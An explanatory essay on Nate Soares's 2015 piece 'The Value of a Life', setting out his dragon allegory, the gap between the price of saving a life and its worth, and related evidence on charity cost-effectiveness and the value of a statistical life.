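# Nate Soares's "The Value of a Life": The Price of Saving a Life and What a Life Is Worth

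## The essay and its story of the dragon

*The value of a life* is a short essay that the AI safety researcher Nate Soares published on his blog, Minding Our Way, in February 2015. Soares argues that the cost of saving a life reflects how cheaply people can still prevent deaths, and that it is a mistake to treat this cost as a measure of how much a life matters. The essay also explains why he supports effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find the ways of helping others that do the most good with limited resources, and to act on them. They compare charities by cost-effectiveness, which is the amount of good a given sum does, measured here in lives saved.

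Soares left Google in 2014 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended. At the end of May 2015, he wrote in *Introductions* (Soares, 2015) that he had been a research fellow there for a little over a year, so he held that post when the essay appeared. He became executive director on 1 June, as his predecessor announced in the *June 2015 Newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2015). By October 2026 he was MIRI's president, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026).

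The price of a life, as used here, is what it costs to save one more life by the cheapest means still available. It is a marginal figure, not an average over all the lives saved so far. The worth of a life is how much it matters, for its own sake, that a person lives. Soares often writes "cost" for price and usually "value" for worth, and he calls the difference between them the gap.

### The village and the tax

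The essay opens with a story about a village of immortals. They do not age past their prime, though hunger or injury can still kill them, and they would go to any lengths to save one another. Then a dragon arrives that is far too strong to fight. It demands a yearly gold tax from every villager, in proportion to age, and will eat anyone who cannot pay.

In the first year the villagers dig with their bare hands and neglect their food and shelter. They fall short, and the dragon takes all their gold and ten of the oldest. They give up the oldest to save the most lives, because the tax is proportional to age and the gold that would cover one villager of 600 would cover two of 300. In the second year they work harder still, collapse in the mines, and lose fifty.

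In the third year the survivors accept that they must look after themselves before they can look after their friends. They hunt, gather, regain their strength, and make picks and shovels. The tools come too late for that year's tax, and the dragon takes a hundred people, the worst loss yet. The year after, it takes two. The new policy works, but anyone who judged it by the deaths in its first year would have sent the villagers back to digging with their hands.

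The dragon, delighted with the villagers' progress, now makes the tax grow exponentially with age, doubling at regular intervals instead of rising by the same amount every year. Older villagers are wiser and dig up more gold per hour. But unless their output keeps doubling too, they each reach an age at which the gold needed to keep them alive would keep several younger people alive, and they then die willingly.

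Many years later the village has grown into a civilisation, with a younger population and a developed economy. Most people no longer mine. Some grow food, maintain shelter or invent tools. Others write books or make films, because entertainment keeps up morale, which keeps up production. An author writes only if the books raise production enough to save more lives than the author could save by mining. Anyone can therefore calculate that saving one more person costs about as much as a thousand cinema tickets.

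### Alice and Bob

Soares then has two citizens argue about what this figure means. Alice concludes that the true value of a life is about a thousand viewings of the latest blockbuster. Bob is outraged and says that a life is nearly invaluable and that nobody can put a price tag on one. Alice answers that if Bob's choices don't fit a consistent price, he could save more people by spending the same money differently. Bob says that he would choose his mother's life over a thousand people's evening at the cinema. Alice replies that the market for lives is efficient and has set the two equal, and that if Bob's intuition disagrees, he will have to fix his intuition.

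Soares thinks Alice and Bob are each partly right. Alice is right about what to do. The villagers are all trying to save each other, so a thousand of them go to the cinema only because the lift in morale brings in enough extra wealth to save more than one person. If they cancelled the outing and spent the ticket money on mining, they would mine less gold and more people would die. Bob's mistake is to refuse any price, because he has to accept the trade if he wants to save as many people as possible.

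Soares sides with Bob on the question of worth, though. The trip to the cinema is a good use of money because it ends up saving somebody, but that doesn't show how the audience's pleasure compares with a whole life. Alice sees that the villagers must treat the two as exchangeable and wrongly concludes that they matter equally. A family in a famine may trade a wedding ring for a sack of flour even if the ring had meant more to them than flour.

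Soares writes that Alice has forgotten the dragon, his image for whatever makes people die against their will while resources are too scarce to save them all. Without the dragon, the villagers would give up far more than two thousand hours of films to save a friend. He allows that even they might not save a life if doing so caused enough pain or made life bad enough for everyone else. This is presumably why he calls lives "nigh invaluable" rather than infinitely valuable.

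Soares acknowledges that the village is much tidier than the real world. Its economy is efficient and its people have organised everything around saving lives, so a life has one price everywhere. In reality, saving a life costs a few million dollars in a developed country and a few thousand in a poor one, and even then "saving" only means delaying death a little. Real people also suffer from scope insensitivity, the failure to care much more when many more lives are at stake. And they rightly care about how people live as well as how long. He thinks the lesson still carries over, because people outside the story are not so different from the villagers in how much they would do for each other if death were not inevitable.

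### The thesis and its premises

Soares argues that a person who wants to save as many lives as possible must act on the current low price of saving a life, but should still regard each life as close to invaluable. The price is the result of scarcity, which doesn't make a life worth any less.

He offers this as a way out for people who see only two options. Some of those he has talked to accept that they need a price and conclude that lives were never worth all that much. Others go on insisting that life is invaluable and back this up with some strange ethics in which saving the most lives is not the right thing to do. The two camps share an assumption, that price and worth must be the same number, and Soares denies it. His case rests on four premises:

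1. Saving the most lives with limited money requires putting a price on a life.
2. Circumstances set that price.
3. The worth of a life shows in what people would give up to save one if scarcity ended.
4. A life has that same worth today.

Soares agrees with Alice that saving the most lives requires putting a price on a life. Her mistake is to treat that price as what a life is worth, when it depends on circumstances. If a villager invents a better shovel, the same labour brings in more gold and the price of a life falls. People still matter as much as they did before, so the price cannot be a measure of how much they matter.

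Even if the price of saving a life is misleading, lives could still be worth rather little. To show that they are worth a great deal, Soares considers what people would do if they were free of the dragon. His model is how the villagers behaved before the dragon came, and for humanity he imagines a distant future rich enough to spend a thousand suns on preventing one untimely death. His argument also requires that a life be worth as much now as in that future, since otherwise the comparison would apply only to the people of that time. The argument depends on these last steps more than the story makes apparent, because after several pages about the villagers, the reader has already accepted that they love each other.

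### Dates and versions

Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography dates Soares (2015), *The value of a life*, to 16 February 2015. Soares also posted the essay to the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. In a note at the top of that version, he says he is writing mostly for people who are not effective altruists or have never heard of the movement, though some Forum readers may find the essay inspiring too.

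The two versions tell the same story and make the same argument, but the Forum version is blunter. On the blog, the gap between the price of saving a life and what a life is worth is that between "a thousand dollars and a thousand suns", and it shows "how bad things are". On the Forum it runs from a few thousand dollars to "a few thousand suns", and Soares swears at this point. He writes on the blog that people may one day measure the worth of a life in stars, if they ever get that far, but on the Forum he writes that they will. Only on the Forum does he follow the line about tearing apart a thousand suns with a flat statement that this is the value of a life. The Forum text has several misspellings and a repeated phrase that the blog text lacks, so the blog version is probably a later revision, in which case Soares became a little more careful about the future when he revised it.

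The essay is more loosely connected to *Replacing Guilt*, Soares's series about acting from one's own wish to change the world instead of from guilt or duty. Soares began the series proper on 19 April 2015, about two months after the essay, when he announced it in *Replacing guilt* (So8res, 2015; So8res is his username). In the collected edition on the AI Alignment Forum, *Replacing Guilt* (So8res, 2022), he arranged the posts in five arcs after two preliminaries. He listed "The Value of a Life" separately, under "Related", next to an older piece called "On Caring".

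The essay appears in a different place in the audio edition, Truda and Soares (2021), *Replacing Guilt*, which Gianluca Truda recorded with Soares's permission. It is episode 23, in the arc called "The dark world", just before "See the dark world", a post about the habit of explaining bad facts until they seem tolerable. The essay probably comes first because listeners need to know the story of the dragon before they hear that post, whose notes link back to the essay as "Allegory of the Dragon".

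### What Soares borrowed, and the weapons underground

Soares opens by referring readers to the blogger Scott Alexander, who he says explains better than he can why anyone who wants to save lives should put a price on them. The essay closes with the last stanza of Wilfred Owen's poem "The Next War", in which soldiers look forward to greater wars, fought against Death and for lives.

Soares clearly draws on a third source, though he does not say so explicitly. He describes the universe as "beyond the reach of God", which is the title of a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky argues that nothing in physics intervenes when events become too terrible, and Soares relies on the same idea when he writes that physics does not depend on what people will accept.

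The debt to the philosopher Nick Bostrom is harder to establish. His "Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005) also has a dragon that devours people year after year until they build a weapon to kill it. Soares knew some of Bostrom's work, since in *Introductions* he credits Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with helping to bring the risks of AI into the mainstream. But the essay mentions neither Bostrom nor the fable, and the two stories have different morals. Bostrom's dragon stands for ageing, which he thinks people have wrongly accepted. Soares's villagers never accept their dragon, and his story is about how the tax affects the price of a life. The fable probably influenced the essay, but the only evidence is the resemblance between the stories.

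In a parenthesis, Soares also mentions that some villagers are designing weapons deep underground, away from the dragon's eyes. Near the end, he tells readers that some people work in the mines to pay the tax while others prepare to confront the dragon, with weapons that will be "powerful indeed, and may prove difficult to aim". Mining corresponds to saving lives at the going price, which for most readers means giving to effective charities. The weapons would remove the cause of the deaths, but the difficulty of aiming them suggests that they could do enormous damage if misdirected.

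Given Soares's job, AI is the obvious candidate, but the essay never mentions AI and the support for this reading is indirect. The best support comes from *I am Nate Soares, AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the EA Forum on 11 June 2015, four months after the essay. Soares said that even with unlimited computing power he would not know how to write a program that reliably pursued a goal as simple as making as much diamond as possible. A program like that, with great computing power and no reliable way to set its goal, is much like a powerful weapon that nobody can aim. In the same session he weighed work on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals that its makers intend, against the fact that children are dying of malaria. He said his rough calculations put alignment "further behind than the globe is poor". This is the same choice as the one between the weapon-makers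 and the miners.

The remaining evidence is thin. One reader of the Forum version wrote of being proud to mine gold "to support the hidden weapon-smiths", without saying who they were. Truda's notes to episode 23 repeat the sentence about the weapons without explanation. The weapons could also stand for research into reversing ageing. The notes to a later episode, "Stop trying to try and try", include a remark that SENS, a foundation for such research, is raising money, and a cure for ageing would be a weapon against death in a fairly literal sense. But it is harder to see why such a cure would be difficult to aim. AI fits the image better, though readers have to get that idea from Soares's other work.

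## Why saving the most lives requires a price

Soares's first two premises are that saving the most lives with limited money requires a price for saving a life, and that circumstances set that price. Simple arithmetic is enough to test both.

Suppose a donor has $40,000 to give to two programmes, one that saves a life for every $5,000 and one that needs $20,000. Splitting the money evenly saves four people through the cheaper programme and one through the other. Giving it all to the cheaper programme saves eight. A donor who refuses to set a price on a life, because they consider life invaluable, has no reason to turn down a $40,000 operation for the first patient who needs one, and so could save one person instead of eight.

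The cheaper programme can't keep saving people at $5,000 each forever. GiveWell (2021), a research organisation that looks for the most cost-effective charities, explains why with a hypothetical distribution of mosquito nets in Nigeria. The first $1 million goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves 200 people at $5,000 each. Another $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250 people at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700 per life, but anyone who gives after the first $1 million pays $8,000 per life.

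The single price is therefore a cut-off, and the donor can pay different amounts for different lives. The donor takes every chance to save a life for less than the cut-off and turns down every chance that costs more. The best opportunity that still lacks money sets the cut-off. In the Nigerian example, it rises from $5,000 to $8,000 once the worst-hit areas have their nets.

### Scott Alexander's version

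Soares leaves the argument for a price to Scott Alexander, without naming a specific essay. He most likely means *Efficient Charity* (2010), though Alexander has also written about the subject elsewhere. The essay compares a donor to an explorer buying Arctic equipment on a small budget. The explorer might like a hand-made scarf, but the money for it could have gone toward a coat. Economists call this an opportunity cost, and explorers grasp it easily because their own lives are at stake.

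Donors find it harder. Alexander's main example is a British appeal in which 11,000 people gave £550,000 to keep a famous painting, the "Blue Rigi", in a UK museum. By his figures, the same money spent on sanitation in African villages would have saved about 1,200 people, at less than £460 each. He thinks most of the donors would have said that a thousand lives matter more than a painting, but didn't see that they were choosing between the two. His point supports Soares's first premise, because it means people who never think about the price of a life still act on one, and usually a bad one.

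Alexander's figures are badly out of date. He reported that saving a child's life cost $500 with nets and $5,000 with antimalarial drugs, and he compared choosing nets to buying the cheaper of two identical televisions. GiveWell now estimates that saving a life costs $5,500 with nets and $4,000 with seasonal preventive malaria medicine.

Alexander also claims that there is only one best charity, but this is true at most for the next dollar donated. GiveWell found in 2024 that one charity's malaria medicine did about twice as much good per dollar in Burkina Faso as in Chad, mainly because more people die of malaria in Burkina Faso. Once the best programme has all the money it can use, the next donation may do more good in another country or at another charity. For this reason GiveWell recommends four charities and warns donors against simply picking the one with the lowest average cost.

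### What the cinema tickets measure

The same reasoning explains the exchange rate in the dragon story, where saving a life costs as much as a thousand cinema tickets. Spending the price of one ticket on mining would save a thousandth of a life, so the villagers should buy the ticket only if it raises morale enough to save at least as much.

Both sides of that comparison are numbers of lives, so the pleasure of watching the film isn't counted. The villagers would have no reason to pay for a film that audiences loved unless it made those audiences more productive at work, and they would pay for a dull film that somehow did.

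Real cinema-goers mostly aren't trying to save anyone, so the price of their tickets shows only what else the money could have done.

### The button

Soares asks readers to imagine a button that picks a random number between one and a million and, if the number is one, kills a randomly chosen person. He asks how much someone would have to pay them to press it. Many people say they wouldn't press it for any amount of money. Soares thinks they are right about how much a life matters, but says they should still press it for $10 and give the money to a charity that saves lives.

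At $5,000 a life, donating the $10 from one press of the button saves 0.002 lives on average, while the press takes 0.000001. A million presses would kill one person on average and raise $10 million, enough to save 2,000. If the payment were half a cent per press, the donations would save as many lives as the button takes.

The lowest payment someone would accept to press the button also shows the price they put on a life. Someone who needs at least $10 is pricing a life at $10 million, and someone who refuses $1 million is pricing it at more than $1 trillion. Anyone who spent money at those rates would pass up a huge number of cheaper ways to save lives. But the calculation depends on donating the payment, because a person who presses and keeps the $10 has put a stranger at risk and saved nobody.

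Soares adds that pressing the button should worry people less than driving for a year, which he estimates carries a one in 10,000 chance of killing somebody. American figures are fairly close to his estimate. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road safety agency, reports 39,254 deaths that year, and the National Safety Council puts the number of licensed drivers at 241 million, which works out to 1.6 deaths for every 10,000 drivers.

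This rate overstates the risk to others, because many of the dead were drivers who killed only themselves. NHTSA records that 24,636 of the dead were drivers or motorcycle riders. Without them the rate is 0.6 per 10,000, which is probably too low, since other drivers killed some of those people. Soares's figure lies between the two. By these figures, a year of driving is about as dangerous to other people as pressing the button 60 to 160 times. Road deaths have fallen since, but not by enough to change the comparison. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* estimates 36,640 deaths for that year.

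### Killing and failing to save

The arithmetic leaves out the fact that pressing the button may kill someone. A person who declines the $10 fails to save people, which most of us think is much less serious than killing. The possible victim also hasn't agreed to the risk and will probably get nothing from the donation.

If only the total number of lives matters, a one-in-a-million risk of death is not a special case. The same reasoning would allow someone to take $6,000 for killing a stranger with certainty, so long as the money went to a charity that saves a life for $5,000. The small probability makes this implication easy to overlook.

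Some people would accept that. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *One Life Against the World* explains that utilitarians, who judge actions by the total good they do, see killing one person to save two as a choice between one death and two, and don't give weight to who does the killing. Soares is less explicit. He mostly writes that pressing is the way to save the most lives, which is true, but he also tells readers to press. The ethics he dismisses as strange would include any rule against killing one person to save others, and most people hold some version of that rule.

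A better reply is that drivers expose strangers to a small risk of death every day without asking them, often just for convenience, and hardly anyone thinks this is wrong. If a year of driving, which carries the risk of 60 or more presses, is acceptable, it is hard to see why one press is forbidden when it pays to save 0.002 of a life.

Driving isn't quite the same, though. Most people whom drivers put at risk also drive, or at least depend on roads, so they benefit in return. Drivers can also lower the risk by taking care, and they need a licence. The exchange still isn't always fair. NHTSA counted 8,553 pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a vehicle among the people who died on American roads in 2024, and some of them will never have driven.

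The reply does show that people may sometimes impose a tiny risk without consent when the benefit is large enough. In both cases, a death would also be a side effect, since the $10 arrives whether or not anyone dies. These points probably justify pressing the button once, but they don't justify the certain killing for $6,000, because no ordinary driver sets out knowing that the journey will kill someone.

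Soares's first premise does not depend on the button. A person who would never press it can still agree that a donation should go where it saves the most people.

### What it costs to save a life

Soares's figure for poor countries, a few thousand dollars to save a life, still holds. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, gives estimates of $3,500 to $5,500. These are averages for grants made from 2022 to 2024, rounded up to the nearest $500. The last column below divides the cost of saving a life by the cost of an item.

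| Programme | Cost per item | Cost per life saved | Items per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 per child per year | $3,500 | about 1,750 |
| Preventive malaria medicine | $7 per child | $4,000 | about 570 |
| Cash incentives for vaccination | $146 per infant | $4,500 | about 30 |
| Mosquito nets | $6 per net | $5,500 | about 900 |

A net costs only $6, but most of the people who sleep under one would have survived without it. The cost of saving a life also varies a good deal around the average. In March 2024 GiveWell made two grants for the same malaria medicine, one in the Nigerian state of Borno at about $3,500 per life saved and one in Togo at $6,500.

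Better tools lower the price of saving a life, as the villagers' shovels did, but a disaster can lower it too. The forum post *Can Bill Gates Save A Life for Under $2,000?* quotes a May 2025 *New York Times* interview in which Gates said that his foundation normally saves lives for $2,000 or $3,000, and was now saving them for less "given the problems that are out there". The post suggests that cuts to American aid may have left cheap ways to save lives unfunded. If so, the price of saving a life fell because more people were at risk of dying from things that are cheap to prevent. This is good evidence for Soares's second premise.

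His figure for rich countries, a few million, is harder to check because the number people usually quote is the value of a statistical life (VSL), not a cost. The VSL is the total that people would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a current VSL of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average.

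The department uses this number to judge whether a safety measure is worth what it costs. A crash barrier that saves a life for $1 million easily passes, and the price of saving that life is $1 million. The VSL is the most the department thinks worth paying. The two would match only if the government had already paid for every safety measure that cost less. The VSL has also risen from $9.6 million for 2015, partly because Americans' real incomes have grown, but higher incomes don't in themselves make people harder to save.

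Readers of the Forum version confused the price of saving a life with what a life is worth almost at once. One asked where Soares had found his few million dollars and what it would cost to save the next life in a developed country. Most answers were about what governments are willing to pay. One reader quoted $9.1 million, which comes from the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), and £1.6 million from its British counterpart. Another gave what health services will spend on an extra year of life, and someone else pointed out that a whole life would come to about 50 times as much.

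Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child's life* likewise reports what the UK is willing to spend, about $1 million. A former head of economic analysis at the US Environmental Protection Agency comes closer to answering the question in The Life You Can Save's *How Much Are We Willing to Spend to Save a Life?*, recalling seeing costs per life saved in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, or even in the millions. Soares's figure is therefore about right, or a little high.

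Mistaking the VSL for the price of a life would change whether people press the button. At today's VSL, a one-in-a-million risk of death is valued at $14.20, so someone who made this mistake would turn down the $10. At the 2015 VSL, the same risk was valued at $9.60, so that person would have pressed the button. Neither figure affects how much $10 can do for children at risk of malaria.

### Is the price really that low?

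In the post *A drowning child is hard to find*, Benjamin Hoffman, who used to work at GiveWell, doubts that donors can save many lives so cheaply. The title refers to the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that people should give to distant strangers for the same reason they would wade into a pond to rescue a drowning child. Hoffman revised the post substantially in January 2020, after a reader found an error.

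Hoffman starts from the roughly 10 million people a year who die from infections, poor nutrition, or causes related to pregnancy and birth. Preventing all of those deaths at $5,000 each would cost $50 billion a year, which he thinks the Gates Foundation could afford for a while. Halving the 619,800 annual deaths from malaria would cost only $1.55 billion a year, which he thinks the foundation could afford almost indefinitely. Yet the large donors haven't done it. He also points out that GiveWell advised Good Ventures, a foundation with billions of dollars, not to give its top charities all the money they could use. Hoffman concludes that either the large donors are hoarding money while millions die, or they know that cheap opportunities to save lives are much scarcer than advertised. In either case, he sees no reason for small donors to step in.

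Alexander Gordon-Brown, the reader who found the error, replied that Hoffman was comparing a yearly cost with a foundation's entire wealth. The Gates Foundation gives away a few billion dollars a year. If it spent $50 billion a year, it would soon run out of money and have none left for cheap opportunities that came up later. Gordon-Brown also objected to the assumption that every death could be prevented at the same low cost. Hoffman agreed that many would cost more, but thought this supported his own view. He argued that if only a small share of the 10 million deaths are preventable at $5,000, charities need much less money at that price than people think.

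The disagreement then depends on how much donors can spend before the price goes up, as one commenter on Kaufman's *There's Lots More To Do* pointed out. GiveWell's experience suggests that the limit is real but fairly high. At a research event, GiveWell (2022) recalled that at the end of 2021 it had found about $450 million worth of opportunities and expected to raise more. A year later it was short of money, because share and cryptocurrency prices had fallen and its researchers had roughly doubled the number of good opportunities. At $5,000 a life, $450 million would save 90,000 people, which is a small part of 10 million, as Hoffman would expect, but far more than any ordinary donor could pay for.

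Hoffman still has a point about what a small donor's money does. GiveWell explains that if someone gives $50 to a charity it was going to fund anyway, GiveWell can move $50 of its own money to the next charity on its list. The donation still does good, though perhaps somewhere else and at a higher price per life saved. GiveWell's estimates also come from models, and Hoffman wants an experiment large enough for the fall in deaths to show up in national statistics. He thinks large donors should have paid for one by now. His demand is reasonable, and more estimates from the same models won't meet it.

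In *There's Lots More To Do*, Jeff Kaufman (2019) responds to Hoffman's advice but doesn't defend the $5,000 estimate. He argues that donors are nowhere near running out of ways to help, since giving $1,000 to each of the billion poorest people would take $1 trillion. He also thinks that people in rich countries who want to do good should be prepared to pay closer to $100,000 to prevent a death before they give up and spend the money on themselves.

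Soares's argument would still hold even if the cheapest life left to save cost that much. The break-even payment for pressing the button would rise from half a cent to ten cents, and a $10 donation would still save, on average, a hundred times as many lives as pressing the button would end.

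## What a life is worth and what the gap shows

Soares's first two premises do not establish how much a life is worth. He needs the other two to show that it is worth a great deal. One is that what people would give up to save a life if scarcity ended shows how much a life is worth. The other is that a life is worth as much today.

### A thousand suns

Soares judges what a life is worth by the thousand suns that humanity might one day tear apart to prevent a single untimely death. One reader of the Forum version agreed with almost everything else in the essay, but objected that the same suns could support trillions upon trillions of beings in splendid conditions for billions of years. The reader argued that however rich people become, they will never have everything they want, so they will always have to choose whom to help. The reader allowed a few exceptions, such as when the person in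 danger is one vast mind running on a computer the size of a star, or when the rescue is symbolic, like the multibillion-dollar effort to save a stranded astronaut in *The Martian*.

The numbers support the reader's view. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, so a thousand suns could supply 40 trillion trillion people with 10 kilowatts each, roughly what an American uses now. If those people were already alive and needed the power, taking it away to save one person would kill the rest. Soares's own villagers wouldn't do that. Their elders go willingly to the dragon once keeping one of them alive would mean that two others die.

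If the suns would only have supported people who don't exist yet, the answer depends on whether adding happy people makes the world better. Cost-benefit analysts usually treat a change in population as neutral. The philosopher John Broome argues in *Cost-benefit analysis and population* (2000) that this is a mistake, because only one level of lifetime well-being can be neutral and adding someone below it is bad. He also thinks the level may be very vague, so that for a wide range of lives, adding one is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Soares writes that he doesn't know how people will weigh preserving lives against improving or creating them.

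Or perhaps nobody would need the suns. Giving up a thousand of them would then be a small sacrifice and would reveal little about what a life is worth. Soares's measure then has the same fault he finds in Alice's. It is an exchange rate set by circumstances, because the number of suns people would give up depends on how many they have and what else they could do with them.

Soares's argument requires only that a life be worth far more than the price of saving it, so it doesn't depend on the suns. If saving a life justified giving up $10 million of what people in rich countries spend on themselves, that would already be 2,000 times a price of $5,000.

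*Is valuing life undervaluing it?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that if any amount of human life were infinitely valuable, the world couldn't get better as long as one person was alive, so there would be no reason to save a second. Nobody could justify a car trip or a plate of nachos either, since both carry a slight risk of death. Soares avoids these problems by calling lives "nigh invaluable".

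### What people pay as they get richer

Economists can't observe a world without scarcity, but they can compare richer and poorer people. If Soares is right, richer people should give up more to avoid death, and they do. *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, a chapter in a 2025 report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, draws on 276 studies in 49 countries and finds that the VSL rises roughly in proportion to income. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* puts the VSL at $8.5 million for the United States and $2.7 million for the world.

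The economists Hall and Jones (2007) offer an explanation in their study of why countries spend a growing share of their income on health. As people consume more, each further purchase adds less to their lives, so a third car does little for someone who is already comfortable. An extra year of life doesn't lose its appeal in the same way, so people will pay more for it as they get richer, even though the year is no better than before. In a later paper, Jones found that under many standard assumptions about what people want, safety eventually takes priority over economic growth.

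Soares needs this mechanism, but it supports only part of his argument. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) explains that people would pay these sums out of their own income for their own safety, whereas Soares's premise is about what people would do for each other. A rich and selfish population could have a very high VSL and still let strangers die.

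The American VSL is about 110 times the country's yearly output per head. At that ratio, a life would be worth a thousand suns when the average income was about nine suns a year. This calculation is too unreliable to take seriously, and the OECD warns that its method is especially uncertain for countries with very high or very low incomes.

Studies disagree on whether the ratio would hold. Masterman and Viscusi, in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, found that in richer countries the VSL rises only about half as fast as income. Costa and Kahn (2004), in *Changes in the Value of Life*, found that in the United States from 1940 to 1980 the VSL rose more than one and a half times as fast as income. The evidence supports Soares's view that the value rises as people get richer, but it can't settle by how much.

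### Monetary value and goodness

These figures don't measure what a life is worth. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, estimated an average VSL of $107,000 in the poorest group of countries and $6.4 million in the richest, but hardly anyone would conclude that a person in a rich country matters 60 times as much as one in a poor country.

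In 1995 some governments thought the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for them, had concluded something very like that. Broome (2024) describes the dispute in *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*. The panel's second assessment report had a two-page box suggesting that the VSL in each country is roughly proportional to income. A group of poor countries objected strongly to the implication that one American life was worth about 20 Indian lives. After several months of argument, the panel changed the report's summary for policymakers but left the box as it was.

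Broome thinks the governments misunderstood the box. Its authors meant to report what people were willing to pay, and they noted that anyone adding up the figures could weight them so that lives counted equally. But they wrote "value" without making clear whether they meant a sum of money or how good it is to save someone. Broome now writes "monetary value" for the sum and keeps "value" for the goodness. Alice also confuses the two when she infers the worth of a life from its price in cinema tickets.

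The confusion can also affect policy. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the harm that carbon emissions do, and deaths made up more than half of the total. The agency valued each death by what people in the country where it occurred would pay to avoid the risk, then added up the values without weighting them. As a result, one Swiss death counts about as much as 20 Bangladeshi deaths. The agency denies that its figures show what lives are worth, but Broome replies that anyone who uses them to choose the best policy is treating them as if they did.

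Money is a poor measure here because an extra dollar does less good for a rich person than for a poor one, and less for someone who may not live to spend it. Broome (2022), in *How to value a person’s life*, compares money to a measuring rod that keeps changing length. If money is worthless to the dead, no sum can compensate a person for certain death. Bob could therefore be right that no amount of money would be enough, even if a life's worth is finite.

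Broome's view also raises a problem for Soares's fourth premise. Broome holds that saving a life is good because it extends the life, and he assumes by default that the good done equals the well-being in the extra years. Saving a child from malaria might add 60 years, while saving one of Soares's future people, who presumably won't age, might add thousands. The future rescue would then do far more good, so what people would pay for it wouldn't show what saving the child is worth today.

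Soares could answer that the child matters just as much, and that a short lifespan is one more thing the dragon has taken. That answer works if "worth" means how much it matters that this person lives, but not if it means how much good a particular rescue can do now. The essay uses both senses without distinguishing them.

### Instrumental value and dignity

Another reader of the Forum version thought Soares was describing the familiar distinction between instrumental and final value (the reader said "terminal"). Something has instrumental value if it is useful for getting something else, and final value if it matters for its own sake. On this reading, the price of a life is its instrumental value and its worth is its final value.

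The second half is right, but a price doesn't measure usefulness. An experienced miner in the village is useful because they dig up a lot of gold, which helps to save other people. The cost of saving the miner depends on the dragon's tax, and would be the same if the miner were lazy. The same reader's better point was that the distinction would persist in almost any universe, though the ratio of prices could be very different. If so, a difference between price and worth isn't in itself a sign that something has gone wrong.

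Bob's protest that nobody can put a price tag on a life sounds like Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant wrote that everything has either a price or a dignity, and that only a thing with a price can be replaced by something equivalent.

Like Kant, Soares contrasts price with worth, but he means something different by worth. For Soares, it is a very large amount that other things can outweigh, and two lives have more of it than one. Kant's dignity isn't an amount, and it rules out treating a person merely as a means to somebody else's good. A person who refuses to press the button for this reason can keep the dragon in mind, agree that pressing the button would save the most lives, and still think it wrong.

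### When price does track worth

Alice's reasoning fails in the village, but it would be partly right in a different economy. Let V be the good done by saving a life, p the price of saving one in dollars, and m the good one more dollar does in its best other use. Saving a life then means giving up p × m of other good.

If p × m is less than V, anyone spending money impartially would move some of it into saving lives. That would use up the cheapest opportunities, so p would rise. It would also leave less money for everything else, so m would probably rise too. The spender would stop when

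p × m = V

Suppose people had reached this point and valued films for their own sake. If a thousand tickets cost as much as saving a life, the last thousand tickets sold would do about as much good as saving the life. Alice still couldn't work out V from the price alone, because p = V/m. In a society where a dollar did ten times as much good elsewhere, people would pay a tenth as much to save a life, even though lives mattered just as much.

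The villagers value films only as a means of saving people. A dollar there saves 1/p of a life, so m is V/p. Putting that into the equation gives p × V/p = V, which is true for any V, so we can't infer V from the price.

In practice, people don't spend impartially, and p × m is usually less than V. The EA Forum post *A way of thinking about saving vs improving lives* illustrates this with two prices. The "seller's price" is the cost of saving a life, which was then about $3,400 through the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for mosquito nets. The "buyer's price" is the most that a society should be willing to pay to save a life, V/m.

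To find it, the post assumes that happiness rises with the logarithm of what a person consumes in a year, so that each doubling adds the same amount. A life of t years at consumption c then contains

V = t × (log c + k)

where k sets the level of consumption at which life is barely worth living. For an American baby, with other Americans paying, the post arrives at a buyer's price of about $10 million. A commenter found an error in the calculus, and correcting it raises the figure to about $23 million.

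The two prices are for different people, since most of the children the nets save live in very poor countries. But the corrected formula also gives a price for saving one of these children. The post puts average consumption in Malawi at $226 a year and estimates k at −2.2. If a child there would live another 60 years, an American who consumes $50,000 a year should be willing to give up about $1 million to save that child, roughly 300 times the seller's price.

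The result changes if the money would otherwise go to people as poor as the child. A dollar does about 220 times as much good for them as for the American, so the most anyone should pay falls to about $4,800, which is close to the seller's price.

Neither figure is reliable. Both would more than double if k were −2, and if k were −2.4 the formula would imply that the child's life is not worth living. The writer calls the formula "totally useless" for choosing between nets and cash for the very poor, and suspects that it fails at such low incomes. But the factor of 220 doesn't depend on k. The case that rich people spend too little on saving lives is much stronger when the alternative is spending the money on themselves than when it is giving cash to the poor.

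### Paying for art

The critic Becca Rothfeld accuses effective altruists of overlooking the value of the arts in her *Washington Post* review of David Edmonds's book *Death in a Shallow Pond*. She writes that nobody dies from not reading Proust, but many people lead shallower lives because the arts are so hard to access. Her argument suggests that we should try to enrich lives as well as save them.

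The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies in *When, exactly, should we prioritize the arts over saving lives?* that the question obscures a consequence. The Against Malaria Foundation saves a child for about $5,000, so moving its money to the arts would mean more children die. Chappell wants critics who favour this to say so openly. He doesn't think saving individual lives must always come first, and he now gives higher priority to reducing the risk of catastrophes that threaten all of humanity.

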